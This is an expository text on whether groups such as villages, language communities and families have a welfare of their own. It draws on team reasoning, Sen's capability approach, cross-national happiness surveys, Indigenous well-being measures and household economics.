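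We can apply both objectives to the village by treating each person's well-being as their payoff and their worst state as the reference point. In Leave, Ana and Ben get halfway from 5 to 7 and Caro reaches her highest level, so mutual advantage is 0.5. It is zero in Stay, which is worst for Ana and Ben, and in Bind, which is worst for Caro. The average is also highest in Leave.

Both objectives use only the payoffs of individuals and leave out the village's own good, so neither gives a holist a value of *g* that can fall while everyone's well-being rises. A team could in principle aim at the village's survival instead, but Bacharach thought that a team should at least prefer any outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the payoffs measure well-being, a team that ranked Stay above Leave would violate this requirement.

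### An experiment with team reasoning

Colman and colleagues tested whether people choose what is best for a pair even when a different choice is individually rational. They had 81 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester, play five games with three options each. Every game had one Nash equilibrium and another outcome that paid both players more. In one game, both players got £8 if they chose the team option and £7 if they chose the equilibrium option. If one chose the team option and the other chose the equilibrium option, they got £5 and £9 respectively. The researchers drew one of the five games at random and paid everyone according to their choices in it.

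| Game | Team option | Equilibrium option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% |

A majority chose the team option in every game. Its lead over the equilibrium option was statistically significant in games 1, 3 and 4, but not in the other two. In each game, more than three quarters of those who chose the team option expected their partner to choose it too. People with that expectation could have earned more by exploiting their partner, so they were not simply trying to maximise their own payment.

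The comparison with the equilibrium option makes the result look stronger than it is. In games 1 and 3, the third option was the best way to exploit a cooperative partner, and 32% and 40% of players chose it. Individual reasoning could also simply explain the 86% in game 4, because a player who thought their partner equally likely to choose any option would expect to earn most from the team option. In all five games, a player who gave 40% weight to the partner's payoff would want to match a partner who chose the team option. The experiment is good evidence against pure self-interest but weaker evidence for team reasoning.

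The same people also played games presented as everyday stories. In a story about collecting for charity, players could give themselves £5 and their partner £6, or keep £6 and give their partner £4. The first option was best for the pair, and 59% chose it. In a story about a prize draw, the options were £5 and £6, or £6 and £2. Giving up £1 now gained the partner £4 instead of £2, but only 23% chose to do it. The players kept the money even when the story was about charity. So if we inferred what was good for a pair from what its members chose, the answer would depend heavily on the story we told them.

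### From a group's choice to its good

*What Is Team Reasoning?* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science) quotes a definition of team preference as "a ranking of outcomes which is revealed in the team's decisions". This is a reasonable description of what a team is trying to do. But if we also treat the ranking as a measure of the team's good, no team can make a decision that is bad for itself.

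Groups do make such decisions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If a majority then votes in September against cutting other spending, the party has a programme it cannot carry out without borrowing, and it may lose the next election because of it. Other groups act against their interests deliberately. A village council might agree to let a reservoir flood its valley because a city needs clean water. The village would then be acting from commitment, as Ben did when he voted to stay. An economist who inferred *g* from the council's vote would wrongly conclude that the flooding made the village better off.

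A team may also choose something that it doesn't rank highest. Karpus and Radzvilas describe a version of Hi-Lo with two outcomes worth 10 to each player and a third worth 9. The players cannot communicate and cannot tell the two best outcomes apart. If they aim for a 10, they have an even chance of choosing the same one, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. They do better by aiming for the 9, because there is only one. Their choice reveals which outcome they could coordinate on, but we would need to know the whole situation to work out what they thought was best.

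Even if a group always chose well, we could not infer from its choices how many points of Caro's well-being a unit of *g* is worth.

Sometimes a group's apparent choice is really its leaders' choice. List and Pettit note that company directors often have the authority to settle the company's view, unless shareholders revolt. List adds that a state can act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs most of its citizens have never considered. Economists who treat a household as a single decision-maker face a similar difficulty when one partner controls the spending. Voting doesn't remove the problem, because the majority still picks Bind if the members vote for their own well-being. Treating that result as evidence of what is good for the village would be doubly unfair to Caro, since Ana's and Ben's gains already count in the sum of well-being and would count again through *g*.

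Peoples and language communities usually have no procedure for making decisions. List distinguishes the attitudes of organised groups from *aggregate* attitudes, which only summarise what individuals think. A survey could measure the aggregate attitude of a dialect's speakers, but the result would depend on whether we used a majority, an average or something else. For the same reason, the political scientist William Riker argued that there is no "will of the people" apart from a voting procedure.

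We could instead watch what the speakers do, but this can mislead us even about what they want. Psychologists have found that students often believe their fellow students are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are. List explains how such mistakes can sustain a practice that many participants privately dislike. A dialect could disappear in the same way. Parents might each want to pass it on but believe that their neighbours prefer the national language, and so raise their children in it to help them fit in. To an observer, the community would seem to be giving up its dialect by choice, although none of the parents wanted this.

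The parents might act differently if they learned what the others thought. List cites research suggesting that public pledges by Chinese parents not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet helped to end the practice. A similar pledge among the dialect's speakers would reveal how much they cared about it. But pledging or voting could not settle whether the dialect's disappearance would be bad for the community, beyond being bad for the speakers.

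## Capabilities that people have only together

When parents stop passing on a dialect, their children lose the chance to speak it. Amartya Sen proposed judging how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are. His *capability approach* can therefore count this as a loss even if nobody minds it. But a conversation takes more than one speaker, so it is less clear whether the lost ability belonged to each child or to the group.

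### From goods to capability sets

In Sen's terms, a *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or getting to work, and a *capability* is the real freedom to achieve it. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out the formal model that Sen published in 1985:

1. Person i has a list of goods, xᵢ. The set of all the lists that i could obtain, Xᵢ, is the person's entitlements.
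2. A function c, the same for everyone, turns goods into useful characteristics. A bicycle, for example, provides transport.
3. Person i chooses a way of using these characteristics, fᵢ, from the set Fᵢ of ways open to them. The result is a list of functionings, bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)).
4. The person's capability is the set of all the results they could reach:

Qᵢ = {fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) : fᵢ in Fᵢ and xᵢ in Xᵢ}.

Suppose Ana and Caro can each afford a bicycle or a set of dialect books, but not both. Let (1, 0) stand for cycling to work, (0, 1) for reading in the dialect and (0, 0) for neither. Ana's capability set contains all three. If Caro has an injury that stops her cycling, her set contains only (0, 1) and (0, 0). They then have the same entitlements but different capabilities. If both choose to read, they also have the same functionings, and only their capability sets show that Ana could have cycled instead.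 Sen makes a similar point about fasting, which Robeyns explains in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* as choosing to starve when one could eat.

The model contains no utilities. Sen's reason for leaving them out is clearest in the case of a disabled man with a naturally jolly disposition. He is as happy as anyone else, and extra money adds less to his happiness than it would to other people's, so a utilitarian would give the money to somebody else. A rule that favours the least happy would not help him either. The philosopher John Rawls compared people's shares of income, liberties and other general-purpose resources, but the man may have as much of these as his neighbours. A capability theorist can identify him as disadvantaged because he cannot do many things that they can.

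The approach can therefore rank two states with the same utilities differently, so it is not welfarist. But each set Qᵢ still belongs to one person.

### Why the individual remains the unit

Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach into a theory of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she derives a list of central capabilities from human dignity and argues that countries should write them into their constitutions and guarantee them to everyone up to a threshold. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she insists that the guarantee go to each person rather than to families or communities, because societies have so often treated women as helpers in other people's projects. A household can prosper while a daughter gets no schooling, and a single figure for the household would hide this.

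Robeyns also accepts normative individualism. Stewart and the development scholar Séverine Deneulin had objected that the approach encourages the belief that people's choices are independent of their society. Robeyns replies that their objection confuses normative with methodological individualism. A normative individualist can believe that people depend on each other in many ways and support policies aimed at particular communities.

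Her examples show society affecting two different parts of the model. Jaap and Joseph own the same kind of bicycle, but Jaap's town has cycle lanes and little crime, while Joseph's has poor roads and many thieves. Jaap can get more out of his bicycle, so society affects how well each man can convert goods into functionings. Sarah and Sigal are equally able and could both go to university, but only Sigal grows up in a family that values study, so society affects which option each of them chooses from the same set.

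This is a good answer to the charge that capability theorists must ignore society. But in both examples, unlike in the case of the dialect, we can describe the surroundings first and then list separately what each person can do.

### When one person's freedom depends on another's choice

Suppose Ana and Ben are the last two speakers of the dialect. Each decides whether to use it, and they have a conversation in it only if both do. In the table, 1 means that a person takes part in such a conversation and 0 means that they do not. Ana's figure comes first.

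| | Ben willing | Ben unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana willing | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana unwilling | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ana and Ben can have a conversation only with each other, so there are two possible outcomes, (1, 1) if they talk and (0, 0) if they don't. Taken separately, each person's set of achievable outcomes is {0, 1}. Combining these sets gives four outcomes, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which one of them has a conversation without the other. The two separate sets therefore contain less information than the joint one. The separate sets would be the same if Ana and Ben were each deciding whether to go for a walk, even though all four outcomes would then be possible.

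We could instead ask what each person can guarantee. Ana can guarantee silence but not conversation, and the same is true of Ben. Together they can guarantee either. This describes the situation correctly, but it also means that Ana could have a guaranteed capability to converse with Ben only if Ben could not refuse. A government that respects both people's freedom can protect their opportunity to speak, for example by paying for a meeting place, but it cannot guarantee the conversation for either of them.

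Basu and López-Calva show that a similar difficulty affects ordinary markets. If two people trade a fixed stock of goods, one of them cannot have the bread that the other has already taken, although economists usually say that people are free to choose anything they can afford at current prices. A bigger set of options is also not always an improvement. If a trader could also choose any bundle that he likes less than the one he already buys, his set might grow enormously, but he would go on buying the same things.

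What a person is free to do may depend on what others want, as well as on the physical facts and how everyone behaves. At a cocktail party with a hundred guests and ten chairs, most people prefer to stand, and one chair stays empty all evening. In a railway compartment with a hundred ticket holders and ten seats, one seat stays empty because the passengers are too polite to take it. Basu and López-Calva think that everyone at the party is free to sit down, but that not everyone on the train is, because many passengers would like the seat.

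Ana and Ben can speak the dialect together, but neither can speak it alone. This is in a way the reverse of the empty chair, where any one guest can sit but not all of them can.

Basu and López-Calva observe that the problem does not arise if we describe the situation as a game, because each player's set of moves does not depend on what the others do. Ana can be willing or unwilling to talk whatever Ben decides. But she values the conversation, and her willingness is only a means to it. Describing the choice as a game shows where she depends on Ben but does not make her less dependent. Basu and López-Calva conclude that, for now, researchers may have to evaluate societies by what people achieve. That would be a considerable loss here, because Ana's silence looks the same whether she has chosen it or has nobody to talk to.

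A person's capabilities can also depend on other people indirectly. In a model by the economist Anthony Atkinson, which Basu and López-Calva simplify, a bicycle lets villagers earn more by working in the next village. Suppose that their earnings are spread evenly from 10 to 20, that a bicycle raises anyone's earnings by half, and that it costs 4 to make. Everyone would gain at least 5, so it would be efficient for everyone to have one. But a monopolist who charges a single price makes the most profit at 7, and villagers who earn less than 14 do not buy. If the range of earnings widens to 10 to 30, the most profitable price rises to 9.5. A woman whose earnings stay at 16 would gain 8 from a bicycle. She would have bought one at the old price but does not at the new one, so she loses a capability because other people became richer.

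Robeyns proposes that we also consider how *robust* a capability is, meaning how likely a person is to succeed if she tries to use it. Her example is women who can achieve professional success but face worse odds than equally talented men. The idea also applies to the dialect. If each of the other speakers has an independent 50% chance of being willing to talk on a given day, Ana's chance of a conversation is 97% with five other speakers, 75% with two and 50% with one. This gives Ana a capability of her own that declines as her neighbours leave. But calculating it requires knowing how the others are likely to behave, so it does not separate her freedom from their choices.

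### Proposals for collective capabilities

Several writers have concluded that the capability approach needs capabilities that belong to groups. The sociologist Evans, in *Collective Capabilities, Culture, and Amartya Sen's Development as Freedom* (2002), argues that institutions which help people act together matter as much for freedom as formal elections do. He warns that elections easily become a "hollow farce" without the possibility of collective mobilisation. He also worries about who controls the cultural influences that shape people's preferences. His main addition to Sen's account is power, since a single worker or villager may have a vote and still be unable to change anything.

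Solava Ibrahim, who has studied self-help groups among poor people in Egypt, is more concerned with what members gain. She uses the term "collective capabilities" for options that people gain by taking part in a group and could not have achieved alone. On her account, these are not a sum or an average of what the members could already do. The conversation between Ana and Ben fits this description well, since neither can achieve any part of it without the other.

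Other proposals concern whole peoples. Robeyns cites David Schlosberg and David Carruthers, who use the idea of collective capabilities to understand indigenous struggles for ecological justice, and Michael Murphy, who argues that political self-determination is a collective capability that development should promote.

In her work on inequality, Stewart describes how groups affect their members' self-esteem and opportunities. Groups also influence what their members value, and Stewart stresses that all these effects can be good or bad. The trust that enables poor families to run a savings club can also enable a militia to terrorise its neighbours, so we cannot assume that every increase in a group's capability is an improvement.

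Deneulin goes further and argues that we should evaluate "structures of living together" as well as the capabilities of the individuals who live in them. She takes the phrase from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who used it for the institutions of a historical community, which are closely tied to relations between people but not reducible to them. For example, Costa Rica has long had better health and education than many countries with similar incomes, and Deneulin attributes this partly to its political history and institutions.

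The dissertation *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice* proposes the most radical change, which is to give group capabilities and group self-determination the entire moral role that individual capabilities and agency have in Sen's theory. This would justify deferring to a group's decisions at the expense of some individual freedom.

### Conditions of freedom and the freedom of members

Sen replied to Evans by distinguishing collective capabilities from "socially dependent individual capabilities". Someone may need other people in order to do something and still be the one who does it. He reserved "collective" for abilities that are not part of any individual's life, such as a nuclear power's ability to kill everyone in the world or humanity's ability to cut child mortality drastically. On this view, Ana and Ben each have an individual capability to speak the dialect, although neither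 can use it without the other.

Robeyns is more willing to keep the term "collective capability", but she defines it as a kind of personal capability, one that people can secure only through the action of a group. The right to vote is an example for people who lack it, because winning it takes a movement such as the campaign for women's suffrage, although individuals enjoy the result. Learning a foreign language does not qualify, because it takes a teacher, or at least books and recordings, but no group has to act.

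Robeyns's definition concerns how people *obtain* a capability. Once women have the vote, each can go to the polling station whatever other women do that day. With the dialect, people still depend on each other every time they *use* the capability. The definition could cover the campaign to open a dialect school, but it would still be difficult to write down separate sets for Ana and Ben. This difficulty does not refute normative individualism. We need facts about the pair to describe what is possible, but each functioning in the joint set is still Ana's or Ben's, and nothing in the table represents a benefit to the dialect itself.

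The structures that Deneulin describes are harder to classify. Robeyns argues that capability theorists should not call everything important a "capability". The political theorist Breena Holland had called the working of the natural environment a "meta-capability", because all other capabilities depend on it. Robeyns answers that ecosystems are a precondition of capabilities. They may matter more than some capabilities, since nothing can replace them, but they are not something that a person can do or be. A constitution or a language can be seen the same way, as a precondition that may be irreplaceable but has no value apart from the lives it makes possible.

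Deneulin could accept this point about vocabulary and still want to evaluate the structures. *Maitreyee* (HDCA 2013), the newsletter of the Human Development and Capability Association, warns that even a study of people's present capabilities may miss something if it accounts for social interaction only through the distribution of resources and the factors that affect their conversion. For practical purposes this seems right, since a country can have excellent schools this year and a political system that is about to ruin them. But this is a reason to study the political system for its effects on people in later years. To show that a structure has value of its own, Deneulin would need a case in which it gets worse but nobody's capabilities ever do.

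Individualists also object that groups can oppress their members. In Bind, the hypothetical state in which Caro's neighbours hold her back, the village keeps its collective capability to survive because Caro has lost her capability to leave. An average would not reveal her loss if her neighbours gained enough. A people might likewise achieve self-determination and use it to silence its women. A theory that defers to the group's decisions would offer these women little, and Nussbaum gives the guarantees to individuals to rule this out.

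But normative individualism does not settle every conflict of this kind. Suppose a village school needs ten pupils and each family has one child. If the school has twelve pupils, one family can leave without affecting the others' schooling, but if it has only ten, a family that leaves closes the school for the other nine. The freedom to move and the opportunity to attend a local school are both individual capabilities. Anyone who thinks the freedom to move should take priority therefore needs a further argument, because each side can say it is defending individuals.

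### Judging groups for the sake of individuals

Even if only individuals matter in the end, it may be right to make a group the subject of a judgment about justice. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, divides normative individualism into the claim that real human beings, including future people, are what ultimately matter and the claim that each of them matters equally. Both claims are consistent with saying that the position of women, as a group, has improved in a country.

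Lyon gives the example of how women in some societies changed the roles of men and women, at home and at work, in the twentieth century. The change altered the options of people not yet born, and nobody could have said at the time which individuals would benefit or how. An evaluation that measured only the effects on existing individuals would have missed much of what was important.

An individualist could reply that we do not need to know who the individuals will be. If it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, we can estimate how many people will live well or badly under each policy and add up the results. The status of women helps us make the estimate but is not itself counted in the sum. Lyon expects critics to want to restate judgments about groups in terms of individuals. The two descriptions are compatible here, since a government can hardly improve the lives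 of unknown future women without changing the position of women.

Lyon's argument limits which groups qualify. Suppose people whose surnames begin with A to M are richer than the rest by coincidence. Nothing connected with the alphabet caused the gap or will affect what their children can do. The inequality may be objectionable, but the argument from future lives gives no reason to treat the two sets of people as groups with their own standing.

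### Ranking and weighting capabilities

Before a capability theorist can rank social states, someone has to decide which capability sets are better. This is easy if one set contains everything in the other and more. It is harder if neither set contains the other, as when Ana can cycle to work but cannot read the dialect, and Ben can read it but cannot cycle.

Counting the options seems too crude, but the economists Kotaro Suzumura and Yongsheng Xu showed that some mild-looking conditions lead to it. They considered a person who cares both about what she chooses and about the menu she chooses it from. Basu and López-Calva report three conditions:

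- adding the same new option to two menus does not change which situation she prefers, as long as her choices stay the same;
- if she chooses the same thing from two menus of two options each, she is indifferent between them;
- for every option, there is some menu from which choosing it is worse than choosing it from the full menu.

Together, these conditions imply that if she would choose the same option from two menus, she prefers the menu with more options. It would then be better to stay in the village when the only alternatives are two other front-door colours than to stay when the only alternative is moving away. Basu and López-Calva doubt the second condition because people care about what they turn down. A useful measure therefore has to weight the options.

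The best-known set of weights is in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In the 1998 version, each country's score on each dimension showed where it fell between a fixed minimum and maximum. For life expectancy these were 25 and 85 years, so a country at 73 scored 48/60, or 0.8. The index was the average of the three scores. In a table that Basu and López-Calva take from the 1997 report, Kuwait ranks 47 places lower by the index than by income per person, and Costa Rica ranks 27 places higher.

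Since 2010 the United Nations has multiplied the three scores and taken the cube root. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and one with 0.7 on every dimension both have an ordinary average of 0.7. Under the newer method the first country gets about 0.62, because a high score on one dimension no longer fully makes up for a low score on another.

Both versions of the index average each dimension over people before combining the dimensions. Suppose that in one country half the people are healthy and educated and the other half are neither, while in another country half are healthy but not educated and the other half are educated but not healthy. Average health and education are the same in both countries, so if incomes are the same too, the index is also the same, even though half the people in the first country lack both health and education. We therefore cannot tell from this national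 figure what any person is able to do.

Someone also has to choose which capabilities count. Nussbaum proposes a fixed list of ten central capabilities, while Sen thinks the people a policy affects should decide through public discussion. Sen's method respects people's own views, but it is risky for a small language community. If the whole country decides, the majority may give no weight to an ability it already has in its own language and has never had to think about.

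### Capability and the Pareto principle

A ranking by capability can conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose the village can spend a grant on a library or a festival. The library would give each villager a capability score of 4 and a utility of 5, and the festival a capability score of 3 and a utility of 6. A planner who maximises capability chooses the library, although all three villagers prefer the festival. This choice violates the weak Pareto principle if we apply the principle to utilities. Kaplow and Shavell explicitly extend their theorem about such conflicts to Sen's approach.

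A capability theorist can answer that the library makes everyone better off, because well-being consists in capability rather than in getting what one prefers. The ranking then satisfies a Pareto principle for capabilities. But the villagers will ask why a planner's measure of their freedom should override their unanimous choice.

The economist Carmen Herrero studied when the two standards coincide. In her model, a planner divides a stock of goods among people whose capabilities each have a numerical score. An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In general, the allocations that are efficient for capability have no clear relation to those that are efficient for utility. If a higher capability score always brings higher utility, at least one allocation is efficient by both standards. With a further technical assumption, every allocation that is efficient for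 capability is also efficient for utility. Both results therefore depend on the assumption that people always prefer to have more capability.

Herrero also showed that the only rule for the planner that meets six conditions is to apply leximin, which starts with the worst-off, to capability scores. One condition is that if some people leave with the goods they received, the planner should not change what the others get. Basu and López-Calva point out that this seems to assume people do not affect each other. Suppose the planner has given dialect phrase books to Ana and Ben, and Ben leaves with his. Ana now has nobody to talk to in the dialect, and the planner would do better to exchange her book for something else. Herrero's model cannot represent this case, because in it each person's capability depends only on their own goods.

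### Measuring what people can do together

Economists have had more success measuring how one person's abilities help another. Basu and the economist James Foster distinguished *isolated illiterates*, who live in households where nobody can read, from *proximate illiterates*, who live with someone who can. A proximate illiterate can ask a relative to read a letter or a medicine label, so Basu and Foster treat such a person as only partly deprived.

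Suppose a village has fifty couples, and fifty of the hundred adults can read. If every couple has one reader, all the illiterates are proximate. If half the couples have two readers and the other half have none, all the illiterates are isolated. The ordinary literacy rate is 50% in both cases. If we count a proximate illiterate as a quarter literate, the effective rate is 62.5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

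Basu, Ambar Narayan and Martin Ravallion later tested the idea with household data from Bangladesh. They found that illiterate adults earned significantly more outside farming if they lived with a literate person. This is good evidence that people share the benefits of an ability within a household. But it concerns what Sen calls a socially dependent individual capability, because the literate person could read alone.

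When nobody has an ability alone, it is natural to count the pairs or larger groups that have it. The linguist Joseph Greenberg did this in 1956 with an "index of communication", the probability that two people chosen at random share at least one language. If 60% of a large population speak only the national language, 20% speak only a dialect and 20% speak both, two people share no language only when one speaks just the national language and the other just the dialect. The probability of this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the index is 0.76.

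If every dialect speaker switched to the national language and forgot the dialect, the index would rise to 1, its highest possible value. People would gain in what they can do together, but the index does not measure what they lose. We can measure that loss by counting the pairs who can speak the dialect with each other. Ten speakers form 45 pairs and five form only 10, so losing half the speakers reduces the number of pairs by about 78%.

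## Evidence on how people and households conceive welfare

Counting the pairs of people who can speak a dialect shows what they can do together, but not whether they think anything besides a person can be well or badly off. To study this question, psychologists have asked people about their own happiness and their family's, and economists have looked at how couples spend their money.

### Whose happiness, and what kind

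A conception of welfare includes a view about who has welfare and a view about what it consists in. Krys, Teyssier and colleagues (2026), in *Happiness Meanders*, describe a questionnaire that varies the two separately. People in 48 countries rated statements like these on a nine-point scale:

| | Life satisfaction | Interdependent happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "The conditions of your life are excellent" | "You make significant others happy" |
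| Family | "The conditions of your family's life are excellent" | "Your family makes significant others happy" |

The statements about interdependent happiness come from a scale that two Japanese psychologists, Hitokoto and Uchida (2015), presented in *Interdependent Happiness*. They designed it to measure a kind of happiness that standard questions about getting what one wants from life might miss. Someone who scores high thinks that the people around her are happy too, leads an ordinary but stable life, and can do what she wants without troubling anyone. In the version that Hitokoto and Uchida (2025) distribute, people rate nine statements from 1 to 5, and the total is their score.

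Hitokoto and Uchida found that the interdependent happiness scale explained Japanese students' general sense of well-being better than American students'. In Italy, Mosca, Maricchiolo and colleagues (2021) concluded that interdependent happiness overlaps heavily with life satisfaction but is not the same thing. A survey in Sapporo, *Determinants of Interdependent Happiness Focusing on the Role of Social Capital*, supports this, since trust, social support and a sense of belonging explained more of the variation in interdependent happiness than in life satisfaction. But the scale may not work equally well everywhere. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) describe the results of earlier tests in different cultures as inconsistent.

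Interdependent happiness is still one person's happiness, even if it depends partly on how her neighbours are doing. Only the bottom row of the table is about a group, and even there an individual gives the answer.

### Family first, by a small margin

Krys, Yeung and colleagues, in *Family First* (2022), compared the two rows directly, using answers from 12,819 people in 49 countries. They asked how strongly "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with each statement, first about that person's own life and then about the family's. They then subtracted the personal rating from the family rating, so a positive difference means the respondent considers a higher level of happiness ideal for the family than for the person.

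The average difference was positive in 48 of the 49 countries and statistically significant in about three quarters of them. It was also small. Psychologists often express such a difference as *Cohen's d*, which here is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The average *d* was 0.20, and a common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. These are some of the results for life satisfaction:

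| Country | Ideal for the person | Ideal for the family | Average difference | Standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 7.90 | 8.10 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Canada | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Colombia | 6.42 | 6.44 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Ghana | 5.81 | 5.78 | −0.03 | 1.43 | −0.02 |
| Japan | 5.32 | 5.94 | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.39 |
| Taiwan | 5.93 | 6.61 | 0.68 | 1.41 | 0.48 |

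Differences between countries account for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The rest is between people in the same country, although some of it is probably noise in how they filled in the questionnaire. Taiwan and Ghana are at opposite ends of the range for life satisfaction, but if the answers in each country followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Taiwanese participant would favour the family more than a randomly chosen Ghanaian only about 64% of the time. Nationality is therefore a very weak predictor of how someone weighs family against self, and a policy adviser or chatbot that relied on it would often be wrong.

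Countries differ much more in how much happiness people consider ideal. The average ideal for a person's own life is over 2.5 points higher in Iceland than in Japan, though people in different countries may use rating scales differently. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* argues that wanting as much happiness as possible is mainly an ideal of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If so, a social welfare function that adds up happiness may conflict with what many people want for themselves, even before any question about groups arises.

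The preference for family happiness is also weaker evidence than it looks. Participants described an ideal person and did not have to give anything up. Someone might think it immodest to call their own life excellent but proper to say the same about their family's life. On average, students made up 83% of each country's sample. The 2026 dataset isn't an independent check, because the researchers collected it with the same scales between 2017 and 2019.

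The answers also do not show whether people think a family has a good of its own. A family whose life is "close to ideal" might simply be one in which everybody is happy, which fits the reductive view. Researchers could test this by describing two families whose members are equally happy, one that has stayed together and one that has drifted apart, and asking which *family* is doing better. If most people chose the first, that would show what they believe about families, but the belief could still be wrong.

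### The trouble with individualism scores

Krys and colleagues found no reliable link between how often people in a country put the family first and any of the country scores for individualism that they tried. In the table, Canada shows a clear preference for family happiness and Colombia almost none. One might expect the reverse, since researchers usually class Canada as individualist and Colombia as collectivist.

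Evidence is mixed on whether culture affects how much people associate happiness with family. *Two Sides of the Same Coin or Two Different Currencies?* reports that when asked for words they associated with happiness, Koreans most often said "family" and Americans "smile". But Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016), in *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, found that a country's individualism score did not predict whether people mentioned family in their definitions. The estimated odds ratio was 1.00, so one more point of individualism left the odds unchanged to two decimal places. Since the scores run from about 0 to 100, rounding could still hide a modest difference between countries far apart on the scale.

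The individualism score itself may be part of the problem. The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede based the best-known one on surveys that asked IBM employees around 1970 what they wanted from a job. Wanting enough time for "personal or family life" counted towards individualism. The management scholars Brewer and Venaik have argued that his index really contrasts orientation towards oneself with orientation towards work. The psychologists Takano and Osaka reviewed comparisons of Japan and the United States and found little support for the common belief that Japanese people are more collectivist.

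Krys and colleagues had more success with *relational mobility*, how freely people in a society can choose and leave their relationships. In the 22 countries with data, the preference for family happiness was stronger where relational mobility was lower, with a correlation of about −0.45. Their explanation is that people who cannot easily leave an unhappy family have more reason to care how it is doing. This is plausible, but it means that some of the concern for the family may be concern for oneself. The statistical evidence is also thin. Only three of the 30 country-level correlations they tested were significant, two of them with relational mobility, and chance alone would produce one or two on average.

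A correlation between countries doesn't have to hold between people. People in low-mobility countries could value family happiness more on average even if, within each country, those who felt trapped in their families valued it least. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring a correlation between people from a correlation between countries.

### Official measures of collective well-being

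Some governments have adopted Indigenous ideas of well-being in which the family, the people or the land is central. The measures officials then use vary a good deal.

The Māori psychiatrist Mason Durie compared health to a house with four walls: spiritual health, mental health, physical health and *whānau*, or extended family. This model treats family as part of an individual's well-being. He Ara Waiora, a framework that the New Zealand Treasury uses alongside its own, covers the natural world and both individual and collective well-being, but has no formula for combining them into one number.

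Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics agency, surveyed Māori adults in 2013 and 2018 for Te Kupenga. Respondents rated how well their whānau was doing from 0 to 10, and separately rated their satisfaction with their own lives. The whānau ratings are members' opinions about the group, and respondents decided for themselves who belonged to it. Two sisters could therefore give different answers because they disagreed about how their relatives were doing, or because one was thinking only of her parents and children and the other included cousins. The results show the proportion of adults who think their whānau is doing well, not the proportion of whānau that are doing well.

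Government statisticians use Canada's Community Well-Being Index to score First Nations, Inuit and other communities out of 100, based on census data about education, employment, income and housing. These data all describe residents and their homes, so the index is less collective than its name suggests. A community's score would rise if everyone in it got a better job and a larger house, even if its language died out.

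Australia's 2020 agreement on "Closing the Gap", which governments negotiated with a coalition of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander organisations, includes targets that depend on facts about peoples. Two of these are a sustained increase by 2031 in the number and strength of Indigenous languages spoken, and a 15% increase by 2030 in the area of land over which Indigenous people have legal rights or interests. Officials could not calculate either figure from a list of each person's welfare. Of all these measures, the language target comes closest to an official value of *g*, the group good.

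The target still doesn't commit Australia to a non-reductive view, because people can agree to it for different reasons. A minister might support it because people who grow up with their ancestral language tend to do better, while an elder might support it because the language matters in itself.

### Whether a household behaves as one

A household is small enough for economists to check whether it acts like a single subject. In the *unitary model*, a household with total income Y chooses each member's private consumption (x₁, …, xₙ) and a shared good Q, such as heating, so as to maximise

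U(x₁, …, xₙ, Q), subject to p(x₁ + … + xₙ) + qQ ≤ Y,

where p and q are prices. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that U might represent a family consensus. He added, as Jayachandran and Voena (2025), in *Women's Power in the Household*, quote him, "Perhaps Arrow will produce a proof that such a consensus is impossible." Gary Becker later showed that U could also belong to an altruistic head of the family who controls the money.

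The French economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the *collective model* in 1988. Each member has a utility function of their own, and the household maximises

μ₁u₁(x₁, Q) + … + μₙuₙ(xₙ, Q),

where the weights μ (mu) add up to 1. This looks like Harsanyi's formula, but the weights describe how much influence each person's preferences have and not how much anyone ought to count. They can change with circumstances, including who brings in the money. If they never changed, the collective model would reduce to a unitary one.

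Suppose Ana and Ben live together on £100 a week, spend it only on themselves, and each have a utility equal to the logarithm of their own spending. The household then spends £100 times Ana's weight on her. If £20 of that income is a benefit paid to Ben, her weight might be 0.4 and her share £40. If the benefit is paid to Ana instead, her weight might rise to 0.5 and her share to £50. In the unitary model, her share would be the same in both cases because only total household income matters. Economists call this prediction *income pooling*.

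Testing whether families pool their income is difficult because people who earn more may also have different tastes. In the late 1970s, however, the United Kingdom replaced child support that had mostly benefited fathers with a cash payment to mothers, a change known as "wallet to purse". Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used this reform as a natural experiment. They studied spending on clothing in the government's Family Expenditure Survey, because it is fairly clear whether clothes are for a man, a woman or a child. After the reform, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. If these families had pooled their income, their spending should not have depended on which parent received the money.

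### Doubts about the British result

Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, replicated the result but found that childless couples had also begun to spend relatively more on women's clothing. They received no child benefit, so something else must have changed their spending, and it may have changed the parents' spending too. This is still disputed, because a later analysis of individual households' records did not find the shift among childless couples.

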